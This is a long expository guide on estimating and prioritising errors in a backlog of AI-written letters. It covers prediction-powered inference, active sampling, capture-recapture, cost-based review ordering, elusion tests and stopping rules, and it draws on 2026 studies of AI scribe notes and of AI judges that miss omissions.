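1. The checker judges all 200,000 letters and flags 5.31%.
2. People read 1,000 random letters and find that 30, or 3.0%, are wrong.
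3. The auditor looks up the checker's verdicts on the same 1,000. It flagged 53 of them, 24 wrong and 29 sound, so its rate in the sample is 5.3%.
4. The checker therefore overcounts by 2.3 points. She subtracts this from 5.31% and gets 3.0%.

She doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity, and the method works however bad the checker is. But she must draw the sample at random from the backlog itself, and nobody should have used the sampled letters to improve the checker's prompt. Survey statisticians have long known this calculation as the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

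A valid estimate can still be imprecise. Here the standard error is 0.59 points, larger than the 0.54 she would get from the people's sample alone. The checker and the people disagree about 35 of the 1,000 letters (29 false alarms and 6 misses), but only 30 letters are wrong, so she has replaced a count of errors with a noisier count of disagreements. If the checker had happened to raise 35 false alarms in her sample instead of 29, her estimate would have dropped to 2.4%, even though people still found 30 wrong letters.

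A later version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the checker less influence:

estimate = error rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of the backlog − flagged share of the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the checker. If the checker flags a larger proportion of the sample than of the whole backlog, the sample probably contains more than its share of wrong letters, so the estimate should come down a little. λ sets the size of this reduction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best λ is almost exactly the difference between the chance that a flagged item is wrong and the chance that a passed one is. For the letters those chances are 45.2% and 0.6%, and the best λ is about 0.44.

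The standard error falls to 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 2.1% to 3.9%, or 4,300 to 7,700 faulty letters. Without the checker, people would have to read about 1,500 letters to get an interval this narrow. In the sample with 35 false alarms, the tuned estimate would be 2.7% rather than 2.4%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no higher than that of the human sample alone. If the checker is useless, the best λ is close to zero.

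Chen and colleagues also prove that even the untuned method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when both use the same random sample and the checker is imperfect. They tested this on Chatbot Arena votes, using human verdicts for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for how often one model beat another were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide, and so nearly uninformative, with Rogan–Gladen. For some model comparisons, intervals from the uncorrected AI verdicts never contained the true rate.

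Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the calibration items have a different error rate from the items under study. This bias matters to a company that calibrates a judge once and uses it for years. In a look-back, the auditor has the full sampling frame and can draw a fresh random sample from it, so PPI++ is usually the better choice.

### Choosing which letters people read

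In prediction-powered inference, people read a random sample. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes giving items a higher chance of selection when the model's answer is uncertain. The auditor then weights each selected item to make up for its unequal chance of selection, so the estimate stays unbiased.

A simple version works with a checker that gives only a yes or no. Nearly half of the flagged letters are wrong, so the status of any one of them is very uncertain, whereas a passed letter is almost certainly sound. If the auditor treats the two groups as strata and applies Neyman's rule, she reads about 260 flagged letters and 740 passed ones. This assumes she has a good estimate of each group's error rate, perhaps from a pilot.

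| How she uses 1,000 human readings | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.75 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 0.59 points |
| Counting errors in the sample, no checker | 0.54 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.44 points |
| Reading more of the flagged letters | 0.32 points |

The last method is as precise as a random sample of about 2,800 letters. It also finds around 120 faulty letters that the organisation can correct straight away, compared with 30 in a random sample.

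It is weakest on the passed letters. She would expect to find only about five wrong ones among the 740, and each letter she reads there represents 256 in the backlog, so one more or one fewer error changes the estimate by 256. Farahat had the same problem in his audit of job postings, where one reading could represent 300 records.

Reading mostly flagged letters can make the estimate less precise, even though that is where the errors are. If she read 900 flagged letters and 100 passed ones, the standard error would rise to 0.76 points, and she would get a better estimate by ignoring the checker. More elaborate versions can fail in a similar way. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that active inference gives noisy estimates and wide intervals when the model's uncertainty scores are poor. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted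 Inference via OPAL*, try to reduce this problem by learning from the data how much to rely on the scores. With a new checker, random selection or a mild preference for flagged letters seems safer.

All these methods treat the human verdict as the truth, so it's worth protecting from outside influence. Farahat found that a reader's judgements about remote work tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary in a posting was visible as when it was hidden. He calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive. The auditor would be wise to hide the checker's verdict from the people reading the letters, since they may tend to agree with it.

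### False alarms add up

A checker often tests each letter against a list of criteria, such as whether the dates are right, the allowances are current and the cited rules exist. If it flags a letter that fails any one of them, every criterion is another chance for a false alarm. With k criteria, each of which wrongly fails a sound letter with probability α, the chance that a sound letter gets flagged is

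1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

which is roughly kα when α is small. Fogliato and colleagues point this out as a limitation of their own method of auditing AI systems. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per criterion, the effect on the letters would be:

| Criteria | Sound letters flagged | Number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1,940 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5,760 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18,550 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 35,330 |

The checker in the example could have three such criteria. If she extended the list to ten, the checker might catch more real errors, but it would also raise over 18,000 false alarms. Anyone comparing the flagged share before and after the change might think the letters had got worse. To keep specificity at 97% with ten criteria, she would need each one to have a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.3%.

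The formula assumes that false alarms on different criteria are independent, but Fogliato and colleagues caution that they may not be. If one oddly formatted group of letters triggers false alarms on every criterion, the total will be lower than the formula predicts. The auditor can avoid relying on this assumption by measuring specificity for whole letters.

She can also require stronger evidence before the checker flags anything. In the audit by Fogliato and colleagues, which had ten criteria for deception, about 80% of conversations passed when the judge was told to flag anything plausible, and more than 90% passed when it needed unambiguous evidence. With a stricter standard, the checker will usually miss more errors too, so she would have to measure its sensitivity again.

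### A correction to automated counts

Mistakes also accumulate when a system works in stages. Veskoukis and Kalles used AI to find research papers on decision trees, a type of prediction model, and to list the personal data and other inputs that privacy laws regulate. The system ended up with 2,329 pairs of an input and a law that covered it. The human reviewer who checked their sample of 1,000 records, which they had split in proportion between two databases, could not see the AI's answers. The review gave an accuracy rate for each stage:

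| What the AI had to get right | Share the reviewer confirmed |
|---|---|
| The paper is about decision trees | 94.1% |
| The industry is correct | 92.3% |
| The input is really an input to the model | 76.0% |
| The type of data is correct | 80.0% |
| The law covers it | 78.6% |

None of the rates is very low on its own, but their product is 0.415, so Veskoukis and Kalles cut the count from 2,329 to about 967.

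They say that this correction removes false alarms but does not add the pairs that the system missed. Their audit suggests that it missed quite a few. At the stage with the lowest accuracy, the AI rejected about 27% of the papers that named a genuine input. If those papers were otherwise like the ones it kept, the true count would be nearer 1,300. They also applied the same multiplier to every industry and law, which is risky if the AI was more accurate for some than for others.

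The letters show the same gap. Multiplying the 10,620 flags by the precision of 45.2% gives 4,800, which correctly counts the errors the checker found but is 1,200 short of the true total.

### Estimating missed errors from two checkers

*Capture–recapture* is a way to estimate how many errors have not been found without reading a large sample of the letters that passed. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch more. If a fifth of the later catch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population.

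The auditor can do the same with two checkers. Suppose people confirm every flag, so that only true errors remain. Checker A has found 4,800 and checker B has found 3,600, of which 2,880 are on both lists. B caught 2,880 of A's 4,800 errors, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, then its 3,600 are 60% of all the errors, and the total is

4,800 × 3,600 ÷ 2,880 = 6,000

Between them the checkers have found 5,520 different faulty letters, so 480 are still missing.

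The calculation depends on the two checkers missing errors independently. Suppose that 1,000 of the faulty letters use an out-of-date allowance, and neither checker can find them because both rely on the same out-of-date table. If A still finds 4,800 of the other 5,000 and B finds 3,600 of them, they will have about 3,456 in common. The estimated total is then 4,800 × 3,600 ÷ 3,456 = 5,000, and the auditor concludes that only 56 faulty letters remain when there are 1,056. She can't detect the mistake from the results, because errors that neither checker can find don't affect the overlap.

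A small overlap can mislead in the other direction, by making the estimate too high. In the deception audit by Fogliato and colleagues, two AI judges flagged 22 and 24 of the same 120 conversations but agreed on only 10. Capture–recapture would put the total at about 53, far more than the 36 flagged by at least one judge. But the judges applied different standards, with one more often objecting to mild concessions under pressure and the other to literal factual lapses. Much of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about what deception is rather than deception that both missed. Capture–recapture needs a single review standard and confirmed errors.

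AI checkers may well share blind spots, because developers train them on similar data. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) used four models from different companies to look for mistakes in the answer keys of benchmarks that test AI on database queries. They reason that if each model is right 65% of the time and the models err independently, the chance that all four are wrong and agree is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. If the models always failed together, it could be as high as 35%. Using models from different companies should help, but can't guarantee independence. Zhou and colleagues also read 200 random entries from one benchmark themselves and found that 34% of the answers were wrong, close to the 37% that their system estimated for the whole set. The auditor can make a similar check by having people read a random sample of the letters that both checkers passed. In the example with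 the out-of-date table, about one in 185 of those letters would be wrong, so a sample of 1,000 should include five or six wrong ones.

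## What to check first, when to stop, and when checking is worth its cost

After estimating that 6,000 of the 200,000 letters are wrong, the auditor still has to decide which ones to read first and how many are worth reading. Suppose a proper review by a person costs $20 per letter, and an error costs the recipient $5,000 in a high-stakes letter and $50 in a routine one. Reviewing all 200,000 would cost $4 million, and 97% of that would be spent on letters with nothing wrong.

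### The ordering rule

She should begin where each dollar of review is likely to prevent the most harm:

priority = chance of error × harm if wrong × share of harm still preventable ÷ cost of review

A letter's chance of being wrong depends on its type and the checker's verdict. One in ten high-stakes letters is wrong, but three in four of those the checker flags are wrong.

The harm from an error includes the harm to everyone who relied on the item. Thousands of people may have followed bad advice on a web page, while a letter usually has one reader. Companies such as Amazon similarly sort their software systems into tiers by importance.

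The third factor changes with time. If a letter gives the wrong deadline for a claim, the organisation can prevent the whole loss until the real deadline passes. After that, there may be only a small chance of an appeal. If 2% of the harm is still preventable at that point, reviewing a flagged high-stakes letter averts about $75 on average, compared with about $112 for an unflagged one whose deadline is still ahead. The unflagged letter should therefore be reviewed first, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

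In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same formula for answers from AI assistants, but replace preventable harm with repairability, meaning how easily a reviewer could correct the answer from the available evidence. They built a test set of 720 answers about finance and science, half of them wrong, and simulated a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by the chance of error alone selected about 142 wrong answers, of which about 43 were repairable. The full formula selected 144 wrong answers, of which about 102 were repairable.

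Despite this gain, the full formula did worse on serious errors. Weighted by severity, it left 67% of the wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 55% for the simpler ranking, because the worst errors in the test set were hard to repair. Park and colleagues also chose the weights themselves and gave no credit for withdrawing an answer that nobody could correct. An organisation can always withdraw a bad letter, so the auditor shouldn't push a serious error down the list just because the right answer is hard to find.

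Working down a ranked list is a shortcut for choosing the best set of items for a fixed budget, which is a *knapsack problem*. The shortcut can miss the best set when single items use up much of the budget. With $100 to spend, she might start with a $60 review that averts $120 of harm and have too little left for anything else, when two $50 reviews would have averted $90 each. With thousands of $20 letters, the loss is negligible.

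The formula also treats each letter separately. If she finds that a wrong letter came from a faulty template, she should raise the chance of error for every letter from that template and rank them again.

### Which letters are worth $20

Assume for now that a review averts all of the harm from a wrong letter, and that the checker has the same 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity for both types:

| Letters | Number | Share wrong | Harm averted per letter | Cost of reviewing all | Harm averted in all |
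|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, flagged | 2,140 | 74.8% | $3,738 | $42,800 | $8,000,000 |
| High-stakes, unflagged | 17,860 | 2.24% | $112 | $357,200 | $2,000,000 |
| Routine, flagged | 8,480 | 37.7% | $18.87 | $169,600 | $160,000 |
| Routine, unflagged | 171,520 | 0.47% | $0.23 | $3,430,400 | $40,000 |

Every high-stakes letter is worth reviewing, including the ones the checker passed. The flagged routine letters are not quite worth reviewing, even though more than a third of them are wrong.

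A review breaks even when the chance of error equals the cost of the review divided by the harm it would prevent. For a $20 review, that chance is 0.4% for a high-stakes letter, where an error would do $5,000 of harm, and 40% for a routine one, where it would do $50. Factories have long used this calculation for parts from suppliers. According to Baudin (2017), the quality expert W. Edwards Deming called acceptance sampling a waste of money and proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calls this the all-or-none rule and notes that it holds only under certain conditions.

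One condition of the rule is that the items are alike. If the auditor treated all the letters as one group, the average error would cost $1,700 and the tipping point would be about 1.2%. At an error rate of 3%, she would follow the rule and read everything, spending $3.6 million on routine letters to avert $200,000 of harm.

For the flagged routine letters, a small change in any one of the assumptions reverses the answer:

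| Assumption | In the example | Reviewing them pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $20 | below $18.87 |
| Cost of a routine error | $50 | above $53 |
| Error rate of routine letters | 2.22% | above 2.44% |
| Checker's specificity | 97% | above 97.3% |
| Checker's sensitivity | 80% | above 88% |

She can't measure any of these well enough to be sure whether the review would be worth its cost. On these figures it hardly matters, since reviewing all 8,480 would lose only $9,600. The conclusion about unflagged high-stakes letters is much more robust, and would still hold if an error cost only $900 or if four-fifths of the harm had already happened.

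The order matters even for letters her staff are certain to review. At 200 letters a day, they need 100 working days to review the high-stakes group. If they start with the flagged letters, they reach 1,600 of the group's 2,000 errors in the first 11 days. In random order, that would take about 80 days, and some recipients would miss their deadlines in the meantime.

### How many errors a ranked queue catches

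In the example, the checker queues 5.3% of the letters, and these contain 80% of the errors. That is optimistic compared with published test results.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) ranked 46,479 AI translations of passages from the Pali Canon, an early collection of Buddhist scriptures. One score combined how unusual the Pali wording was with how far a translation differed from two other models' versions. The top 20% by this score contained an estimated 61% of the major errors, or 55% when Metzger chose the score's weights using some passages and tested them on others.

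A panel of three stronger models did better by scoring each translation out of 100. In a sample of 3,000, the worst-scoring 5% contained 59% of the major errors and the worst-scoring 10% contained 82%. However, the same three models had also labelled the errors, with a human translation to help them, so the test partly measured how consistent their own judgments were. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, then labelled 500 translations, deliberately including many hard cases. The panel's worst-scoring 20% of these contained 74% of the major errors.

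| Ranking | Share reviewed | Errors caught | Most a perfect ranking could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, unusual wording and disagreement | 20% | 61% | 100% |
| Translations, stronger models, AI labels | 10% | 82% | 100% |
| Translations, stronger models, human labels | 20% | 74% | 100% |
| Financial answers, model's own confidence | 20% | 37% | 66% |
| Financial answers, model's internal activity | 20% | 45% | 66% |
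| Fake-speech verdicts, closeness to the cut-off | 20% | 61.5% | 100% |

The translation figures cover only major errors. The last column is there because a queue can't catch more errors than it has places. If 30% of answers are wrong, as in the financial test, a queue that holds 20% of the answers can catch at most two-thirds of the errors.

The financial results come from *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on questions about company filings. Reviewing only the answers that changed when the model was asked again would miss most of its errors, because 19% of all its answers were wrong but stayed the same over eight repeats, while 11% were wrong and inconsistent. Asking the model whether its answer was true caught 37% of the errors, barely half of what was possible. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, caught 45%.

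A probe could in principle rank old letters too. The auditor would need the original prompts, some answers already marked right or wrong to train the probe on, and the model's internal weights. Needing the weights rules out most commercial chatbots. Probes that Wang trained on one set of financial questions also did worse on another set.

*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) is the source for the last row. It tested 4,080 recordings that a detector had judged real or fake, and the detector's score predicted its mistakes well. Like the other results, this one came from replaying a queue on items with known answers. Human reviewers working through a real queue would miss some of the errors they were shown.

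### A random sample beside the search

A ranked search can't provide an error rate, because it finds the worst letters first. If the auditor reported a running error rate as she worked down her list, it would be 75% after the flagged high-stakes letters, 10% after the rest of the high-stakes group, and 18% after the flagged routine letters. It would reach the true 3% only when she had read everything. Metzger's sample of 3,000 was skewed in the same way by design, with extra high-risk translations. In the sample, 6.9% had major errors, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

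The US tax agency, the IRS, keeps the two jobs apart, with random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and targeted ones to collect it. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated ways of combining them on real audit data from 2006 to 2014, with 600 audits a year:

| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average bias in estimated underpayment | Typical spread between runs |
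|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Pure targeting found the most money but gave the most biased estimate, even though a statistical model filled in the unaudited returns. The last method removes the bias with the same kind of weighting as active inference. It both finds money and produces an estimate, but any single estimate can be far off.

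In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) show how much the weights matter when the items sought are rare. They kept all 1,251 illicit transactions from a million simulated bank transactions and sampled 2,502 of the others. A detector that flags everything appears to have 33% precision on this set, but applying the weights gives the correct figure of 0.12%.

The auditor reads all the high-stakes letters and a random 1,000 of the routine ones. In her estimate, each high-stakes letter counts once and each sampled routine letter counts 180 times, so if 22 of the routine letters she reads are wrong, she estimates about 4,000 wrong routine letters in total. The routine sample costs $20,000 and averts about $1,100 of harm, so it is a waste by the ordering rule. She pays for it to find out whether the letters she plans to leave unchecked are as harmless as she thinks.

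### Testing what was set aside

Lawyers have a standard check for a search like this, called an *elusion test*. In US lawsuits, both sides must hand over relevant documents, often from a collection too large to read. Each side uses keywords or a ranking model to pick out the likely ones, and the rest form the *null set*. As the law firm Sidley describes the test, the party that searched then reviews a random sample of the null set, which includes any documents it had already read and judged irrelevant. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

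The checker passed 189,380 letters, which are the null set. Of these, 1,200 are wrong, so the elusion rate is 0.63%. If the auditor read 2,400 of the passed letters, she would expect to find about 15 errors and would estimate that the checker had missed between 700 and 1,900 in total.

That sample size is close to standard in the field. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents to the number needed for a margin of error of two percentage points. In the patent dispute O2COOL v. Deal Genius, one party sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, according to the ruling on FindLaw. That result implies about 490 missed documents, though anything from about 140 to 1,800 is plausible.

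e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that the judge in the City of Rockford case required an elusion test for an ordinary keyword search and found the burden proportionate. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reports that the test is becoming more common, partly because other measures need very large samples when relevant documents are rare.

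A checker can have a low elusion rate and still miss many errors. Here the elusion rate is 0.63%, but the checker found 4,800 errors and missed 1,200, so its sensitivity is 4,800 ÷ (4,800 + 1,200) = 80%. Even with a sensitivity of only 50%, the elusion rate would be just 1.6%. The auditor therefore has to compare the errors missed with the errors found.

Mistakes by the human reviewers can distort this calculation too. Suppose they read all the flagged letters and wrongly clear 480 of the 4,800 bad ones. Sampling the unflagged letters won't reveal this, so she would calculate that the search had found 78% of the errors when the true figure is 72%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents people have already reviewed.

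### When to stop

If the aim is to prevent harm with reasonable effort, the auditor stops when reviewing the next letter on the list is likely to prevent too little harm to justify the work. In the example, she stops after the high-stakes letters, having found only a third of the faulty letters but averted 98% of the harm.

An organisation with a duty to correct its errors may instead set a target, such as finding 80% of them. A common method is to search until few new errors turn up, run an elusion test, and search more if it fails. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this is biased because repeating the test makes the search likely to stop on a lucky sample. Suppose the auditor reads 300 unflagged letters and stops if all are right. If 0.63% of the unflagged letters are wrong, she has a 15% chance of passing. If she tries five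 times with a fresh sample each time, and the extra searching finds almost nothing, she has a 55% chance of passing at least once.

They solve this by drawing the sample before the search starts. Her first random sample contained 30 wrong letters. She doesn't tell the searchers which letters these are, and she counts how many they find on their own. Once they have found 28 of the 30, she can be 95% confident that they have found at least 80% of all the wrong letters. She fixes the required number in advance, so checking the count every day doesn't make the result less reliable.

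A larger sample lets her stop sooner. With 30 known errors, she has to keep searching until she has found 28 of them, and by then she will probably have found about 93% of all the errors, well beyond the target. With 158 known errors, she needs 135, or about 85%. Overshooting adds a lot of work because errors get harder to find as the search goes on. In simulations by Lewis and colleagues on news articles, the most laborious search for one topic took 14 times as much work with 14 known items as with 30. The smallest sample took the least work for a topic that covered only 0.24% of the articles, where known items were hard to find. For a topic that covered 3%, the same as the error rate in the letters, a larger sample reduced even the typical amount of work.

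### Choosing between a census, a sample, a ranked search and a blanket remedy

Leaving aside the cost of running the checker, the options compare like this:

| Option | Letters read | Cost | Faulty letters found | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | $20,000 | 30 | $51,000 |
| Ranked search, flagged letters only | 10,620 | $212,400 | 4,800 | $8.16 million |
| Ranked search, all high-stakes letters | 20,000 | $400,000 | 2,000 | $10 million |
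| The same, plus flagged routine letters | 28,480 | $569,600 | 5,200 | $10.16 million |
| Census | 200,000 | $4 million | 6,000 | $10.2 million |
| Paying every recipient as if the letter were wrong | 0 | $109 million | 0 | $10.2 million compensated |

Reading only the flagged letters finds more than twice as many errors as reading only the high-stakes ones, but it prevents less harm. Reporting the number of corrected letters in a press release would therefore make the worse choice look better.

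On these numbers I would not choose any single row.

 The cheapest sound plan is a census of the high-stakes letters, flagged ones first, with a random sample of the routine letters beside it.

A blanket payment looks absurd for the whole backlog but can make sense for part of it. Suppose the organisation has decided to compensate everyone who got a wrong letter. Paying without checking costs the full amount for each letter. Checking first costs the review, plus the payment if the letter is wrong. Paying everyone is therefore cheaper when

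share wrong > 1 − (cost of review ÷ payment)

If a payment is $50 and a review is $20, checking first costs less than paying everyone when fewer than 60% of the letters are wrong. The flagged routine letters are below that threshold, so checking them first costs about $39 a letter and saves $11. If nine in ten letters from one bad template were wrong, checking would cost $65 a letter and paying everyone would cost $50. For a $5,000 payment the threshold is 99.6%, so the organisation should nearly always check. Higher review costs also strengthen the case for paying everyone, and US regulators ended up replacing their review of foreclosures with payments. Recipients would still need a warning not to follow the advice, because a payment doesn't correct it.

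### Objections to ranking by expected harm

The auditor rarely knows how much harm an error will do. She has sorted the letters into two types and guessed what an error costs in each, but some letters will be in the wrong type. If 1% of the errors in routine letters cost $5,000, the average routine error costs about $100 instead of $50. Reviewing a flagged routine letter is then worth $38, nearly twice what the review costs.

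Rough guesses can still produce a useful order for checking. When Park and colleagues randomly altered their repairability scores, the full formula still beat ranking by risk in 84% to 100% of trials, depending on the size of the changes. Raising all the inputs to those scores by 0.2 removed the advantage. Consistent bias is therefore a bigger worry than random error. The random sample is her best protection against that bias, provided that her staff record how serious each error would have been as well as whether the letter was wrong.

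The other objection is that ranking by dollars is unfair, because it puts people with small claims last, and $50 may matter more to a poor recipient than $5,000 to a rich one. In the IRS simulations, the methods that recovered more money also audited higher-income people more. Many people would be comfortable with that because an audit is a burden. But a look-back offers help, and the same ranking would give it first to those with the most money at stake.

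She can partly answer this objection by measuring harm as its effect on the recipient's life, so that a lost week's rent counts for more than its dollar value. She can also let anyone ask for a check, although that only helps people who suspect something is wrong. And she doesn't have to let the ranking decide whose letters go unchecked. Adding the flagged routine letters costs $9,600 more than the harm it averts, which seems small next to the $10 million at stake in the high-stakes group, and it corrects 3,200 letters that the organisation already has reason to doubt.

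Finding each of the 800 wrong letters among the unflagged routine ones would cost about $4,300, to repair $50 of harm. Few organisations would pay that, and the money would do more good for almost anyone else on the list.

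## Experiments on how well people and models find errors

The checker in the letters example catches 80% of the wrong letters and passes 97% of the sound ones. Researchers who tested real checkers in 2026 usually found that a checker did only one of these things well. They also found that the number of errors a checker reports can depend heavily on its instructions.

### An audit of three AI scribes

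An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician should then check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and looked for errors in the resulting 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. UK clinicians talked to actors in 57 of them, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

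The search had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, went through every note twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one known type of error, and on the last for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model discarded the ones it rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, compared each remaining candidate with the transcript and tried to refute it. When they disagreed, a third model decided.

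About one in ten of the candidates that reached the third step survived, leaving 618. They came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified error (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several passes could report the same mistake, the researchers estimated that there were about 265 distinct errors.

Some of the errors could harm patients. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. One note gave half the paracetamol dose that the doctor specified. Another called a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, because the name on the recording was inaudible. The rate is partly due to the set-up, since the scribes had no patient record from which to take names and dates. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations,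 and ranged from 13.5% for one group of written scenarios to 43.4% for the UK consultations with actors.

The models cost about $530 to run, or 94 cents a note. At that price the auditor would pay about $188,000 to check all 200,000 letters, nearly half the cost of having people read the high-stakes ones.

### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues had told the models on the panel to refute a candidate if they could defend doing so, and to refute it whenever they were unsure. To see how much these instructions mattered, they had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again. This time they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went on file, even if the point was minor or arguable. They changed nothing else.

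| Who judged the candidates | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review kept every candidate that the panel had upheld and added 889 more. A little over a quarter of these notes contain an error by the panel's standard, and nearly all of them do by the lenient one. Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate, because nothing outside the experiment can show which standard is right.

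The 95% interval around the 31.3% accounts only for which consultations were sampled. Auditing ten times as many notes would narrow the interval but not the gap between 28% and 97%. Readers therefore learn very little from a published error rate unless the organisation also publishes its review standard.

Replacing one strict model with the other doubled the share of notes flagged as having an error. An auditor who switches to a new model halfway through a look-back could therefore see the error rate jump even though the letters are no worse. Adding a second model and a tiebreak hardly changed how many notes were flagged, but it did change which ones. Claude Opus 5 alone and the full panel each flagged 32 of the 115 notes, and five of the 32 were different.

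The instruction affected some kinds of error far more than others. Across the whole audit, the panel was most likely to uphold candidates about a wrong dose or measurement (32.2%), which a model can settle by comparing two numbers. In the smaller sample, the panel upheld only 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. In the letters, two checkers should agree about a wrong deadline under almost any standard, as they would about a wrong dose, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a paragraph is misleading.

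I would use a looser standard when searching for errors than when publishing an error rate, where a strict standard means few people will dispute the errors counted. A high-stakes letter is worth a $20 review if there is even a 0.4% chance that it is wrong, so a checker that drops every doubtful case would leave out many letters that someone should read.

### What clinicians made of the findings

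Two clinicians each judged a sample of candidates without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. The first, a study author who designed the method, accepted 20 of 21 upheld findings as genuine errors. The second, Hannah Warren-Miell, had no other part in the study and accepted 12 of 12. False alarms therefore seem uncommon among the 618, although with samples this small, either result is compatible with a precision as low as about 77%.

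The clinicians also accepted all 13 candidates in the samples that the panel had rated important but rejected. Between them they turned down one item in 46. Perhaps the panel was stricter than an ordinary clinician would be, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree with whatever error someone shows them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it included no made-up errors for the clinicians to reject. In another test, the first clinician reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected and agreed with the panel on all eight that the clinician felt able to judge, but most of those items showed only part of the note.

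Clinicians seem to find far fewer errors when nobody points them out. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Staff who check AI flags will probably find more errors than staff who read unaided, but they may simply be agreeing with the flags. An auditor can test for this by adding false flags to passages she knows are correct.

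The researchers can't calculate their method's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many errors all twelve passes missed. Nobody examined the 7,780 candidates that the first model discarded as unimportant. The researchers also had no notes written by clinicians for comparison, and they didn't measure how many of the errors a doctor would have caught before signing. Real consultations are longer and messier than those in the audit.

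Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which paid for the study and sells tools for evaluating AI output. The company stands to gain if buyers conclude that AI notes need checking. The researchers say they used none of its products to measure the errors. They published their prompts, model versions and findings, so others can run the same audit on other scribes.

### Errors of omission

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier scribe audits by human reviewers. The share was lower partly because the panel upheld 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications.

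A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI judges can notice that something is missing. The researchers corrected notes against the transcripts, then removed a fact in 293 cases and added or altered something in 202. Each judge scored the damaged note and the intact one, and the researchers counted how often the damaged note got the lower score. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

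In a look-back, the auditor has no intact copy of the note to compare against. When judging one note at a time, the version that best separated the two groups flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission and 32.1% of intact notes. Its Youden's J is therefore 0.10, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would multiply any error in the flagged share by about ten. A version told only to check the note's contents for accuracy flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of intact notes, so it is useless for finding omissions.

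According to the researchers, the judge misses omissions because they leave no text for it to examine. Rewording the prompt or asking the judge eight times didn't solve this. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. Done in separate steps, this caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. Putting the whole procedure in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost for a single note. Both methods failed when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

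If all 6,000 errors in the letters were omissions, such as a failure to mention the right to appeal, the first method would catch about 1,480 of them and also flag about 5,240 letters with no errors, a precision of 22%. The auditor could probably do better with a checklist for each type of letter, because she knows that every refusal should mention the right to appeal. She would still need the case file to find out whether a letter had left out something specific to the recipient.

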